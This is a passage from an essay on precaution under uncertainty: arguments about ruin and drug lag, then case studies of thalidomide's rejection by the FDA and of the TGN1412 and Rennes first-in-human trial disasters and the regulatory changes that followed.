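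Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution when the condition holds. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, the best level of early use was 10 with no prospect of learning, 4 with that prospect, and less than 2 if the society also couldn't reduce what had accumulated. With γ at 2, the prospect of learning raised early use, but when Gollier and colleagues added irreversibility, it could raise or lower early use depending on how much the society expected to learn. Precautions can be irreversible too. A factory that has installed expensive filters can't get its money back if the pollutant proves harmless.

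The danger of a suspected poison may still be reason enough to use less of it. The result concerns only the extra caution that comes from expecting to learn more, and it applies only to risk, not to ignorance.

### The argument from ruin

A large enough benefit can outweigh quasi-option value. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that some harms are too great for any benefit to outweigh. They call such a harm *ruin*, a loss without recovery, as when a gambler loses all his money and has to stop playing. For society, ruin would mean something like human extinction or the end of life on the planet.

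They first argue that small chances of ruin add up. If each exposure has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the probability of ruin after *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 10,000, it is about 1% after 100 exposures, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. Each exposure looks reasonable by itself, but the same reasoning also justifies the next one, so the total risk keeps growing.

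They then argue that ruin is an infinite harm because it lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Experiments and past records don't help either, because conclusive evidence of ruin would arrive too late. In the example above, no pilot would both reveal the harm and leave time to cancel the release.

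Taleb and his co-authors apply the precautionary principle only to harms that can spread through a whole system. They leave small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the damage from an accident is local and well studied. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, because farmers grow them over huge areas and they can cross with wild plants. Most medicines would be left to cost-benefit analysis too, because a drug that damages the liver harms only the people who take it.

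The arithmetic of repeated exposure is correct if the chance of ruin stays the same each time. But if experience halves that chance with each exposure, the total probability of ruin in the example never exceeds two in 10,000. The argument is also weaker against a one-time decision.

The main criticism is that if any chance of ruin makes an option infinitely bad, the alternative is infinitely bad too, because it also carries some chance of ruin. The calculation then can't rank the two. For example, refusing modified crops might, with a tiny probability, leave the world unable to replace a staple food after a new plant disease. Pascal's wager has the same problem. It argues that a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, but that argument works equally well for rival gods. The criticism is also an extreme form of Sunstein's objection.

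Taleb and colleagues answer that some risks are practically zero. The earth has survived natural variation for three billion years, whereas engineered crops have no such record. They also write that a rise in the probability of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is not much of a worry. But if the harm were infinite, a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would already be intolerable. Once they allow a threshold, somebody has to estimate whether the risk from modified crops is above it, which is the sort of estimate they hoped to avoid. A more modest rule survives this criticism. It gives great weight to a small difference in the chance of ruin and counts how many times society will run the risk.

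### The drug lag

Patients who die while waiting for a drug are hard to count, and they may never have heard of it. Patients injured by a bad drug may find a lawyer, so a regulator who wants to avoid blame has a reason to be slow. Since the 1970s, economists and doctors have tried to measure the harm from this delay, which they call *drug lag*.

In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a new drug works, as well as proof that it is safe, and removed the 180-day limit on the FDA's decision. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active substances a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. A model fitted to the earlier years, based on prescription sales and spending on doctors, predicted about 41 a year for the later period. He then compared the value of the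 missing drugs with the money that patients no longer wasted on useless ones, and concluded that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases.

The number of new drugs clearly fell, but why it fell and how much harm this did are less certain. The model is based on 15 annual observations, and its estimate of the law's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. For example, the thalidomide disaster may have made companies more cautious even without a new law. A comparison with Britain, which had its own thalidomide scandal, partly answers this objection. American introductions of new drugs fell from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to 0.52 times in 1966–71.

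Peltzman also found no convincing evidence that the law had reduced the share of new drugs that were ineffective, but his data leave room for doubt. Using American Medical Association evaluations, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or as poor value compared with a cheaper alternative, and 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share fell by half, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Peltzman argued that the money wasted on such drugs stayed at about the same fraction of the benefit from all new drugs.

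A deeper disagreement is about how buyers learn what a drug is worth. Peltzman relied largely on sales, assuming that doctors and patients gradually stop buying drugs that disappoint them. A reply to him, *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, describes new drugs as *credence goods*, whose quality buyers can't reliably judge even from use. It argues that good trials can reveal a drug's quality, but that without a regulator to judge the trials, cheap, poor ones drive out expensive, good ones. An essay on the Cato Institute website gives this view some support, reporting that drug companies generally made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in the freer markets of Latin America than in the United States.

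Peltzman wrote little about unforeseen harm in his article because he left the law's effects on safety to a longer study. Wardell compared safety in *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (1974) and found that Britain, which admitted new drugs more readily, had more poisonings from them than the United States. But these were a very small part of all harm from drugs, and British patients gained from useful drugs that Americans got later or not at all. Wardell judged that Britain fared better overall, though he admitted that there were few data for measuring benefits. Britain also monitored drugs more rigorously after approval, so his study supports quick release with good surveillance rather than quick release alone.

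The case against delay is strongest for fatal diseases. Regulators normally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* reports a calculation that the best chance to accept for pancreatic cancer is 23.9 to 27.8%, because taking a useless drug harms a dying patient much less than missing a useful one. Withholding approval also doesn't stop people from taking risks. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, argues that patients waiting for an approved treatment often turn to unproven ones outside the FDA's control. He considers the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 to have had enormous net benefits.

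American law now offers many ways to shorten the wait. More than half of the products approved between 1980 and 2022 used a special designation or a faster pathway, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. But hurrying reviewers can increase error. Carpenter, who studies the FDA, told Harvard Magazine that doubling the penalty for missing a deadline could at least quadruple the resulting error (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008).

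Measures of delay can also miss the worst cases. *Transition from drug lag to drug loss in pediatric oncology* compares Japan with the United States. Among children's cancer drugs that Japan eventually approved, the median wait after American approval fell from 48.9 months to 21.1 months for drugs approved after 2017. But this median leaves out unapproved drugs, and a substantial share of the newer drugs remained unapproved after two years.

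### Trial and error, and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky extended the case against delay to technology in general. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people discover what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes. A rule that allows only trials guaranteed to be free of error prevents this learning, so society loses both the technology's benefits and the knowledge that would have made it safer. Because nobody can predict most dangers, Wildavsky preferred building resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens, to spending heavily on prediction. He accepted that prevention makes sense when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

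The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, had already objected that trial and error is a good method only if there is reason to think the errors will be small. A small pilot meets this condition for most drugs, but not for something that can spread from the first trial. Wildavsky's argument therefore supports starting small much more strongly than releasing to everyone at once.

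Gene therapy shows how one error can slow learning across a field. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, joined a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Diet and medication largely controlled his illness. Researchers infused him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and he died four days later after a massive immune reaction. The FDA then halted the university institute's gene therapy trials, and investors and volunteers became wary of the field. The FDA did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017, when it approved one for a form of blindness.

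The death explains only part of the 18 years that opponents of delay can point to. Several children in a French trial later developed leukaemia from a different kind of gene therapy, which led to new suspensions. Early methods also often failed to deliver genes well enough to treat a disease, and researchers spent much of the period developing better viruses to carry them. A faster return to the old methods might have hurt more patients without curing many.

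Gelsinger's death may also have been foreseeable. Investigators found that the researchers had not properly reported serious reactions in earlier patients, that the consent form did not mention monkeys that had died after receiving a related virus, and that his ammonia level was too high for the trial's own rules. Better reporting might have saved him without slowing other researchers. Halting the institute's trials to fix its reporting had a clear purpose, but fear of the whole field was much less useful.

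### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the timing problem behind these disputes, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they can't see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, businesses and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

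Drug trials can miss rare but fatal harms. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people, the upper end of the FDA's range for Phase III, has only a 26% chance of including even one death caused by the drug. If a million people then take the drug, it will kill about 100 of them. Those deaths may reveal the risk, but only after the drug is in wide use.

Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to correct by actively looking for errors and preferring technologies that people can change or abandon without great expense. This can justify choosing a product that seems slightly worse if it is easier to change or abandon, just as quasi-option value can justify leaving a valley undeveloped. Staged exposure follows the same advice, but it works only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. A harm that takes ten years to appear may reach everyone who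 uses the product, even if the early stages showed no problems.

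## Thalidomide: a refusal that stopped a harm nobody had predicted

Thalidomide had been on open sale in West Germany for four years before doctors there realised that it caused birth defects. By then American officials had kept it off the US market for 14 months without knowing about the defects. The case is therefore a useful test of restraint when the harm is unknown, although the officials knew more by the end than at the start.

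### A sleeping pill with no lethal dose

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide as Contergan in the autumn of 1957. Its main selling point was safety, because an overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could easily kill. Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* (Open Book Publishers) reports that mice survived more than 5,000 mg of thalidomide per kilogram of body weight, whereas 300 mg/kg of a common barbiturate killed half of them. The first clinical report covered 300 patients, but it had no comparison group and included no information on how long they had taken the drug.

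Grünenthal advertised Contergan as harmless. By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Companies sold the drug in 46 countries, and *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that doctors received free samples to give patients for morning sickness.

### Kelsey's review

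The American company Merrell applied to the FDA on 12 September 1960 to sell thalidomide. Supervisors gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency six weeks earlier. They thought a sleeping pill would be an easy case for a beginner. The law required proof of safety but not of effectiveness. Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless a reviewer told the company that its application was incomplete and listed what was missing.

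In her recollections, which the FDA published, Kelsey says that all three reviewers found problems. The chemist found gaps and mistranslations of German documents. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed very little of the drug, so their survival might not show that it was safe. The clinical evidence consisted of about thirty doctors' reports, and Kelsey objected that many were "more testimonials than scientific studies". Merrell sent more material, which the reviewers also found inadequate.

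In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence. Four of his patients had developed tingling and coldness in their hands and feet after taking thalidomide for at least 18 months. Stopping the drug eased the symptoms but did not end them. Grünenthal had been receiving similar reports since April 1959, according to Open Book Publishers, but later that year the company told a worried neurologist that it knew of no such side effects. British packs had carried a warning since September 1960, the month of Merrell's application. In May 1961 Kelsey complained to Merrell that it had not been open about the nerve damage.

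Her question about pregnancy followed from the nerve damage. If taking the drug for a few months could injure an adult's nerves, nine months of it might injure a fetus. Kelsey also had reasons to think a fetus might be more vulnerable than its mother. In the 1940s she and her future husband had found that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine, which adult rabbits broke down quickly. By 1960 doctors knew that an antibiotic, chloramphenicol, was especially toxic to very small babies, and that hormones given to prevent miscarriage had masculinised some girls before birth.

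Merrell's only study in pregnancy covered the last weeks. The company refused to do another but offered to print a warning that the drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown. That warning would have come too late for many women. UNSW Embryology's *Abnormal Development* puts the dangerous period at 20 to 36 days after fertilisation, when a woman may not yet know she is pregnant.

### How doctors found the cause

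In May and June 1961 the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar limb defects at a Sydney hospital. He had never seen such a case in seven years there, and thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had taken. The hospital stopped using it in June, but *The Lancet* did not publish McBride's letter until December. Sydney University Press reports that in Germany the paediatrician Widukind Lenz found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy. He wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug later that month.

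The cause was hard to see because the drug harmed the fetus at doses that only made the mother drowsy. Women who took it after the dangerous period had healthy children. Some women did not know they had taken it, because it was also an ingredient in cold and flu remedies. Josef Warkany, a leading specialist in birth defects, still doubted the link in April 1962.

The absence of American cases could have been a strong clue, but it misled the German paediatrician Weicker. He had considered thalidomide as the cause by August 1961 but dropped the idea because he wrongly believed that Americans were also taking it widely. Kelsey recalls that a letter from the German manufacturer gave the impression that the drug was on sale in the United States. When Weicker asked American hospitals about limb defects, only a centre in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, reported any, and he discounted those cases.

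Thalidomide damaged about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*, and many more died in the womb. The FDA traced about 17 affected children in the United States, and the mothers of roughly half had obtained the drug abroad. The United States had about three times West Germany's population, so the same sales per person might have harmed some 15,000 American children.

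The other American cases came from Merrell's trials. The company had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to an estimated 20,000 patients. The FDA knew of only thirty or forty of these doctors. Merrell had told many of the rest that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. The trials exposed far more people than a modern Phase III trial does, and the company learned almost nothing from them. Merrell's first warning, in December 1961, went only to the doctors named in its application. The FDA did not get the full list of doctors until late April 1962, and its inspectors then had to visit them one by one to collect the remaining tablets.

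### What one success proves

Kelsey held up the application because the evidence of safety was poor. Nobody had yet shown that thalidomide harmed a fetus, and her first objections did not concern pregnancy. She later said they were "really on theoretical grounds" and that the news from Germany surprised her. A general demand for evidence can therefore prevent a harm that the regulator has not thought of.

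The FDA had some warning, however. It knew from early 1961 that the drug damaged nerves, and it soon suspected some danger in pregnancy, though it did not foresee babies born with missing arms and legs. Kelsey recalls that the nerve damage worried her more than the question about pregnancy.

The refusal also depended on luck. Kelsey thought Merrell might have prepared its application so badly because it expected easy approval after the drug's success in Europe. A few careful trials in adults with insomnia could have answered her first objections without revealing anything about embryos. If Merrell had submitted such trials in September 1960, thalidomide might have been in American pharmacies by Christmas, as the company hoped. A demand for better evidence protects against an unforeseen harm only if the evidence could reveal that harm, or if gathering it takes long enough for the harm to appear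 elsewhere.

The harm appeared in other countries. The United States benefited from waiting while German, British and Australian women took the drug, and none of the studies that Kelsey requested uncovered the defects. If every country had waited without testing the drug in pregnancy, none would have learned about the danger. East Germany also rejected thalidomide and had no known cases, but its refusal did not reveal why the drug was dangerous either.

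The case also does not show how often such caution is worthwhile. An official who rejected every application would have stopped thalidomide, along with every useful drug of the period. To judge the practice, a historian would also have to count the useful drugs it delayed, as the drug-lag studies tried to do for the years after 1962.

Delaying thalidomide did patients little harm, though it may have done some, because they had other sedatives whose dangers doctors understood. Merrell argued that people could not kill themselves with thalidomide as they could with barbiturates. Kelsey accepted that there was some truth in this but thought it did not outweigh what was still unknown about the drug. The familiar alternatives and modest benefit made this a good case for restraint.

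### Unforeseeable or untested?

Grünenthal did not foresee the birth defects, but it could probably have found them. *A Barrier to Understanding Teratogenicity* (Nangle, Shah and colleagues, 2025) explains that until the 1950s most scientists believed nothing from outside could affect a child in the womb. Animal experiments were already overturning this belief when the company developed thalidomide. The idea that the placenta acts as a barrier also gave little reason to think drugs were safe in early pregnancy, because most drug-induced defects arise between the third and sixth weeks of development, and the mature placenta forms between the eighth and twelfth.

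In 1904 John Ballantyne, an Edinburgh lecturer, had already listed poisoning among the conditions that affect the fetus. *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored* (Anderson, 2016) examines the claim that doctors should have acted on this warning, along with two other supposed missed chances in Britain: an early system for reporting drug reactions and a proposed drug regulator. Anderson concludes that the disaster would probably still have happened in some form even if Britain had taken all three.

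Animal tests from the time provide the stronger evidence that the harm was foreseeable. Grünenthal gave thalidomide to mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits for 30 days but did not measure how much reached their blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the British distributor, Distillers, warned in 1960 that the drug might seem harmless only because animals absorbed so little of it. He later found that a finely ground version in sugar solution, like one sold for children, was highly toxic to mice.

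According to Botting's chapter, published by Open Book Publishers, nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before people took it. The suppliers later argued that such tests were not normal at the time. Botting counters that the developer of meprobamate, a sedative first described in 1954, had mated treated rats and examined their young. This example shows that a company could have run such a test, but not that the tests were standard. Botting's chapter is partly a polemic against opponents of animal experiments, and other writers disagree with him. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* mentions in passing that the lack of limb defects in pregnant rodents helped the drug win approval in Europe. *The History and Implications of Testing Thalidomide on Animals* (2011) treats whether such tests took place as controversial.

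Even a company that tested thalidomide on pregnant animals could have missed the harm by choosing the wrong species. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that mice showed none of the typical limb defects at 4,000 mg/kg, whereas 0.5 mg/kg is enough to harm a human fetus. Nobody in the 1950s could have worked out the reason, which is probably a difference in cereblon, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. When thalidomide binds to human cereblon, the cell destroys SALL4, a protein involved in limb development. Mice and rats have a different amino acid at one position in cereblon, which prevents this.

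Rat tests could show some harm, because treated females often had smaller litters after some of the embryos died. But a researcher could easily have missed deformed young, since rats tend to eat them and defects in such small skeletons are hard to see without staining. The deformities were much clearer in rabbits. Somers began testing pregnant rabbits in November 1961 and published his results the following April, reporting young with shortened front legs.

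The birth defects were therefore foreseeable, though nobody predicted them. A method available in 1957 would have revealed them in rabbits within months, although a company that used only rats or mice might have found nothing alarming. After the disaster, British experts recommended testing drugs on pregnant animals of two species, rabbits and either rats or mice. Using two species reduces the chance of choosing the wrong animal but doesn't remove it, as the first human trial of the antibody TGN1412 later showed.

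### The Kefauver-Harris Amendments

Congress had argued over new drug laws for five or six years before news of Merrell's distribution of thalidomide ended the deadlock. Congress then passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in 1962. Together with regulations issued in 1963, they changed how companies test drugs and how the FDA approves them.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting human trials | A company could begin without showing the FDA its evidence | It must first submit chemical data, animal results and a trial plan |
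| Oversight of trials | The FDA might not know who had the drug | The company must name its investigators and report at least once a year, and at once if alarming side effects appear |
| Patients in trials | Many did not know that the drug was unapproved | Doctors must obtain consent |
| Approval | Proof of safety, with automatic approval if the FDA missed its deadline | Proof of safety and effectiveness, with no automatic approval |

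The requirement to prove effectiveness, which caused most of the later argument about drug lag, would not by itself have stopped thalidomide, because the drug did help people sleep. The controls on trials addressed more directly what had gone wrong in the United States. If they had been in force in 1960, the FDA would have known which doctors had the tablets and could have ordered them to stop much sooner. But the new rules needed enforcement. Kelsey recalls that companies later distributed dimethyl sulfoxide just as widely and with too little control, and that the FDA again learned many of the doctors' names only afterwards.

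### The drug's return

In 1965 a doctor named Sheskin reported that thalidomide relieved erythema nodosum leprosum, a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it for this condition in 1998. The approval also allowed doctors to prescribe the drug for other diseases as a last resort. The New York Review of Books reports that many people born with thalidomide injuries felt betrayed.

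The FDA allowed sale only under *restricted distribution*, which limits who may prescribe, dispense and take a drug. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. Women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. Pharmacies could supply only four weeks' worth at a time.

Nobody could have designed these rules in 1960, because they depend on knowing that the drug harms embryos very early in pregnancy. A regulator who knows only that the evidence is thin has to restrict the drug for everyone, because they can't tell who it would injure and who could safely benefit.

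Restricted distribution also depends on doctors, pharmacists and patients following the rules. Brazil has used thalidomide for leprosy too, and *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* reviews the problems with its controls. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* describes how Brazilian researchers monitor newborns for defects that match those caused by thalidomide, to detect cases the controls fail to prevent.

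## TGN1412: a first human trial that went wrong in all six who got the drug

Animal tests available at the time could have revealed the danger of thalidomide, but animal tests of TGN1412, an antibody that affects the immune system, gave false reassurance. On 13 March 2006 six healthy men in London became the first people to receive it, and all six were in intensive care within 16 hours. The researchers had misjudged the drug, and they had also scheduled the doses so close together that the sixth man received his before they could see how the drug affected the first.

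### What the antibody was meant to do

T cells are white blood cells that help direct the body's defences. A T cell normally becomes active when it recognises a particular target and also gets a second signal through CD28, a receptor on its surface. TGN1412 was a *superagonist*, meaning it attached to CD28 and activated the cell without the first signal. The German company TeGenero hoped to treat two kinds of disease with it: a form of leukaemia in which T cells are deficient, and autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue.

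TeGenero aimed to treat autoimmune disease by stimulating T cells because it expected the drug to act mainly on *regulatory T cells*, a minority that restrain the others. An equivalent antibody had done this in rats and relieved their autoimmune disease. But most T cells carry CD28, so nobody could easily explain why the drug would favour the regulatory ones. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) suggests that the failure to investigate this may have been the root cause of the disaster.

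Immune cells communicate through proteins called *cytokines*, and a sudden flood of them, a *cytokine storm*, can damage organs throughout the body. A letter to the ethics committee on TeGenero's notepaper had described the risk of a noticeable cytokine reaction as low but not zero, so the main danger was not strictly unforeseen. But nobody expected such harm in every man who received the lowest dose. T cell numbers had risen in animals, so nobody predicted that these cells would almost vanish from the men's blood.

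### From 50 milligrams to 0.1

TeGenero based its starting dose on the *no observed adverse effect level*, the highest dose that had caused no observed harm in animals. Monkeys had received 50 mg per kilogram of body weight once a week for four weeks, with only moderate rises in a few cytokines. *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL) and 1st dose*, a presentation by Sims for an industry taskforce, sets out the rest of the calculation. Adjusted for body surface area, 50 mg/kg in a monkey is equivalent to 16 mg/kg in a person. The usual method then divides by at least 10, which would have allowed a starting dose of up to 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero divided by 160 and chose 0.1 mg/kg, one 500th of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

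A margin of this kind protects people who are somewhat more sensitive than the animals. It doesn't protect them if the animals can't have the reaction at all, because the dose the animals tolerate is then unrelated to the dose that makes people ill.

Sims compares this with a method that starts from the *minimal anticipated biological effect level* (MABEL), the lowest dose likely to have an effect in a person. For an antibody, a researcher can estimate it from the share of receptors the drug occupies. If *C* is the drug's concentration in the blood and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half the receptors, the share is roughly *C*/(*C* + *K*). A 70 kg man given 0.1 mg/kg gets 7 mg, which in 2.5 litres of plasma makes *C* about 18.7 nanomoles per litre. *K* for TGN1412 was 1.88 nanomoles per litre, so the drug would have occupied about 90% of the receptors.

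Such a high share may be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor. For one that activates it, Sims suggests staying below 10%, which gives a starting dose of about 0.001 mg/kg. A laboratory test on human T cells, using the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived, points to about 0.003 mg/kg. The men received about 100 times the lower of these doses. Their dose was tiny compared with the monkeys', but it was enough to produce close to the drug's maximum effect in a human.

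### Ten minutes apart

TeGenero planned to treat 32 volunteers in four groups of eight, at 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 5 mg/kg. In each group, six would get the drug and two a placebo. Researchers would observe each group for at least 14 days before treating the next, but within a group they would treat a new volunteer every ten minutes. According to the volunteers' information sheet, this staggering was "for practical reasons".

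Neither the medical assessor at the British drug regulator nor the ethics committee questioned the ten-minute interval between dosing one volunteer and the next. The committee did ask how the company had calculated the volunteers' seemingly high payment and whether it would screen them for tuberculosis.

The first man received TGN1412 at 8:00 and the sixth at 9:00. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes what followed, as recorded by the hospital doctors who later took over the men's care. Five of the six developed a severe headache, typically about an hour after the infusion, and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. They then had vomiting, diarrhoea and high fever, and their blood pressure fell after about four hours. Twelve hours after his dose, one man could no longer get enough oxygen and needed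 a ventilator. Fearing that the others would deteriorate as fast, doctors had moved them all to intensive care by the sixteenth hour.

The men's lungs and kidneys were failing and their blood was not clotting properly. Doctors gave them steroids, a drug to block T-cell activity and a form of dialysis. All six survived, spending between 4 and 21 days in intensive care. The sickest man had dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes, and Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (2006) mentions amputations. Most of the men also had trouble concentrating and finding words in the following weeks. *Living in LALA land?*, a later review of antibody design, describes the injuries to some of them as permanent.

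### Why the monkeys had not reacted

The regulator tested the same batch of the drug and found no contamination. It also found no mistake in how the unit had given the drug. According to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*, the regulator concluded that the effect was "not predicted from apparently adequate pre-clinical testing", and the men's lawyers called its report a whitewash.

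An early explanation was that the antibody did not fit the monkeys' version of CD28 as well as the human one. St. Clair still gave this as a possibility in 2008, in *The calm after the cytokine storm*. But *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reported that the outer part of the receptor was identical in humans and in the 25 monkeys whose CD28 gene was sequenced. The drug also attached to monkey T cells as well as it did to human ones.

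Humans and the monkeys probably reacted differently because the receptor is on different cells in each. *Effector memory T cells* have met an infection before and respond quickly when it returns, partly by releasing cytokines. In humans many of them carry CD28, so TGN1412 could switch them on all at once. In the monkeys these cells have no CD28. The drug attached to other T cells but did little harm, because it could not activate the cells that caused the storm. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* points out that nobody knew this in 2006.

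Tests on human cells had also given no warning. When government scientists later repeated the standard test, mixing the drug with human white blood cells in liquid, the cells again released few cytokines. St. Clair reports that a team then tried six arrangements and got a strong reaction when it first dried the antibody onto a plastic surface, or when it added the kind of cells that line human blood vessels. Laboratories could have done this in 2005, but they had no particular reason to choose those arrangements, so the harm is harder to call foreseeable than thalidomide's.

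It was much easier to foresee that the animal tests might mislead. Four months before the trial, Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences had warned that most drugs of this type are so specific to their human target that they may have little effect in the animals used to test them. The researchers could not have known how their prediction would fail, but they had good reason not to rely on it to give six people the drug at once.

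### The gap between doses

Leaving a longer gap between volunteers requires much less understanding of the drug than choosing a better starting dose. Staff can stop giving the drug after the first man falls ill, even if they hadn't thought of cytokines and don't know why the monkeys stayed well.

But the gap between doses has to be longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose six people are due to get a drug one after another, and staff stop as soon as they see a clear sign of trouble in the first. The table shows how many have had the drug by then. The first three delays come from the London trial, and the last is invented.

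| Time until the first clear sign | 10-minute gap | 3-hour gap | 24-hour gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour (headache) | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 hours (falling blood pressure) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 hours (first man moved to intensive care) | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 days (a slower harm) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A three-hour gap would have been enough only if staff had taken the headache seriously. Many volunteers get headaches, including some given a placebo, so a cautious planner would have allowed a day.

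Faster blood test results could have shortened the gap. One cytokine, TNF-α, rose from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre in the first hour, a much clearer sign of harm than a headache. But the trial sent its samples to an outside laboratory, and the results were not available while the men were getting worse. The relevant delay therefore lasts until somebody knows about the harm, including any wait for results. The Royal Statistical Society's working party recommended that trial plans state this delay.

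Staff must also be able to recognise the harm from one case. Using a standard test, the working party calculated that six reactions among six treated men and none among two on placebo would arise by chance about 3.6% of the time. One reaction in one man could not reach that level of statistical significance. But healthy young men almost never suffer organ failure within a day, so a single case would have been enough reason to stop.

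Without the 14-day gap between groups, the researchers might have given the drug to another 18 men, at doses up to 50 times as high. But TeGenero had hardly spaced out the dosing of men within a group.

The working party called a sufficient wait a "proper interval". It saw no compelling reason to treat volunteers together except speed, cost, convenience and somewhat neater measurements. In one of its alternative designs, researchers treat volunteers in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, and wait after each pair. Six pairs need five waits, so a one-day interval would add about five days at each dose, and a ten-day interval would add 50, or 200 over four doses.

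Researchers still have to guess when they choose the interval. They can base it on how long the drug stays in the body and how quickly it acts, but a harm they have not thought of may develop more slowly than the effects they know about.

### The Duff report and the European guideline

The British government appointed a group of experts under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to recommend changes. Its final report in December 2006 made 22 recommendations, according to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* (Day, 2006). Several dealt with predicting a drug's effects in people. The group wanted regulators to consult independent specialists about high-risk drugs, and companies to share results from unpublished trials. It also favoured calculating starting doses from the lowest dose expected to have an effect, as well as from toxicity in animals.

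For new and potentially risky drugs, the group also recommended giving the first dose to one person and waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. Researchers call this *sentinel dosing*. The group added that first trials of drugs affecting the immune system might be better done in patients than in healthy volunteers, who take the risk with no prospect of medical benefit.

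A lower starting dose can't replace sentinel dosing. Sims points out that researchers who start low must still raise the dose until the drug has an effect, and any harm that comes with that effect will appear then. With fivefold increases, like the first one TeGenero planned, a trial that began at 0.001 mg/kg would pass 0.1 mg/kg on its third increase. Each increase needs its own sentinel because no one has been given that dose before. Starting low helps because early signs are more likely to be mild, although with some drugs a small increase in dose can turn almost no effect into a very large one.

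Later evidence suggests that a lower dose would have spared the men, although St. Clair thought in 2008 that nobody would ever know. BioCentury's *TGN1412* (2015) reports that a Russian company renamed the antibody TAB08 and put it through a first trial in 2013 without adverse effects. One of the antibody's discoverers explains in *The rise and fall of the CD28 superagonist TGN1412* that reduced doses favour regulatory T cells in humans, as TeGenero had hoped.

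The European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, issued a guideline on first human trials in 2007. It did not revise the text until 2017, after a death in France.

### The Rennes trial

In January 2016, healthy volunteers in Rennes were taking BIA 10-2474, a drug for nerve pain from the Portuguese company Bial. Earlier groups had taken single doses or smaller daily doses without serious harm. Six men then began taking a larger daily dose. On the fifth day, one of them fell ill and went to hospital. The other five took their next dose the following morning. The first man died, and the others also went to hospital, some with serious brain injuries.

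The kind of sentinel dosing that the London trial needed would not have prevented this. If one man had started a day before the others, he would have seemed well for four days, and they would each have taken about four doses by the time he fell ill. To protect them, the trial would have had to wait until he finished the whole course, and then allow some extra time for delayed effects. If the harm came from repeated exposure, single doses could not have revealed the danger either.

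The trial also needed a *stopping rule*, a decision made in advance about which events halt dosing. Without one, staff have to judge under pressure whether the drug made a volunteer sick, and the next dose may be due before they know. A rule that suspends dosing for everyone after any serious unexplained illness gives them time to find out, and does little harm if the illness turns out to be unrelated. Such a rule would have spared the five men in Rennes their last dose, but they had each already taken five, and nobody can be sure how much difference the last one made.

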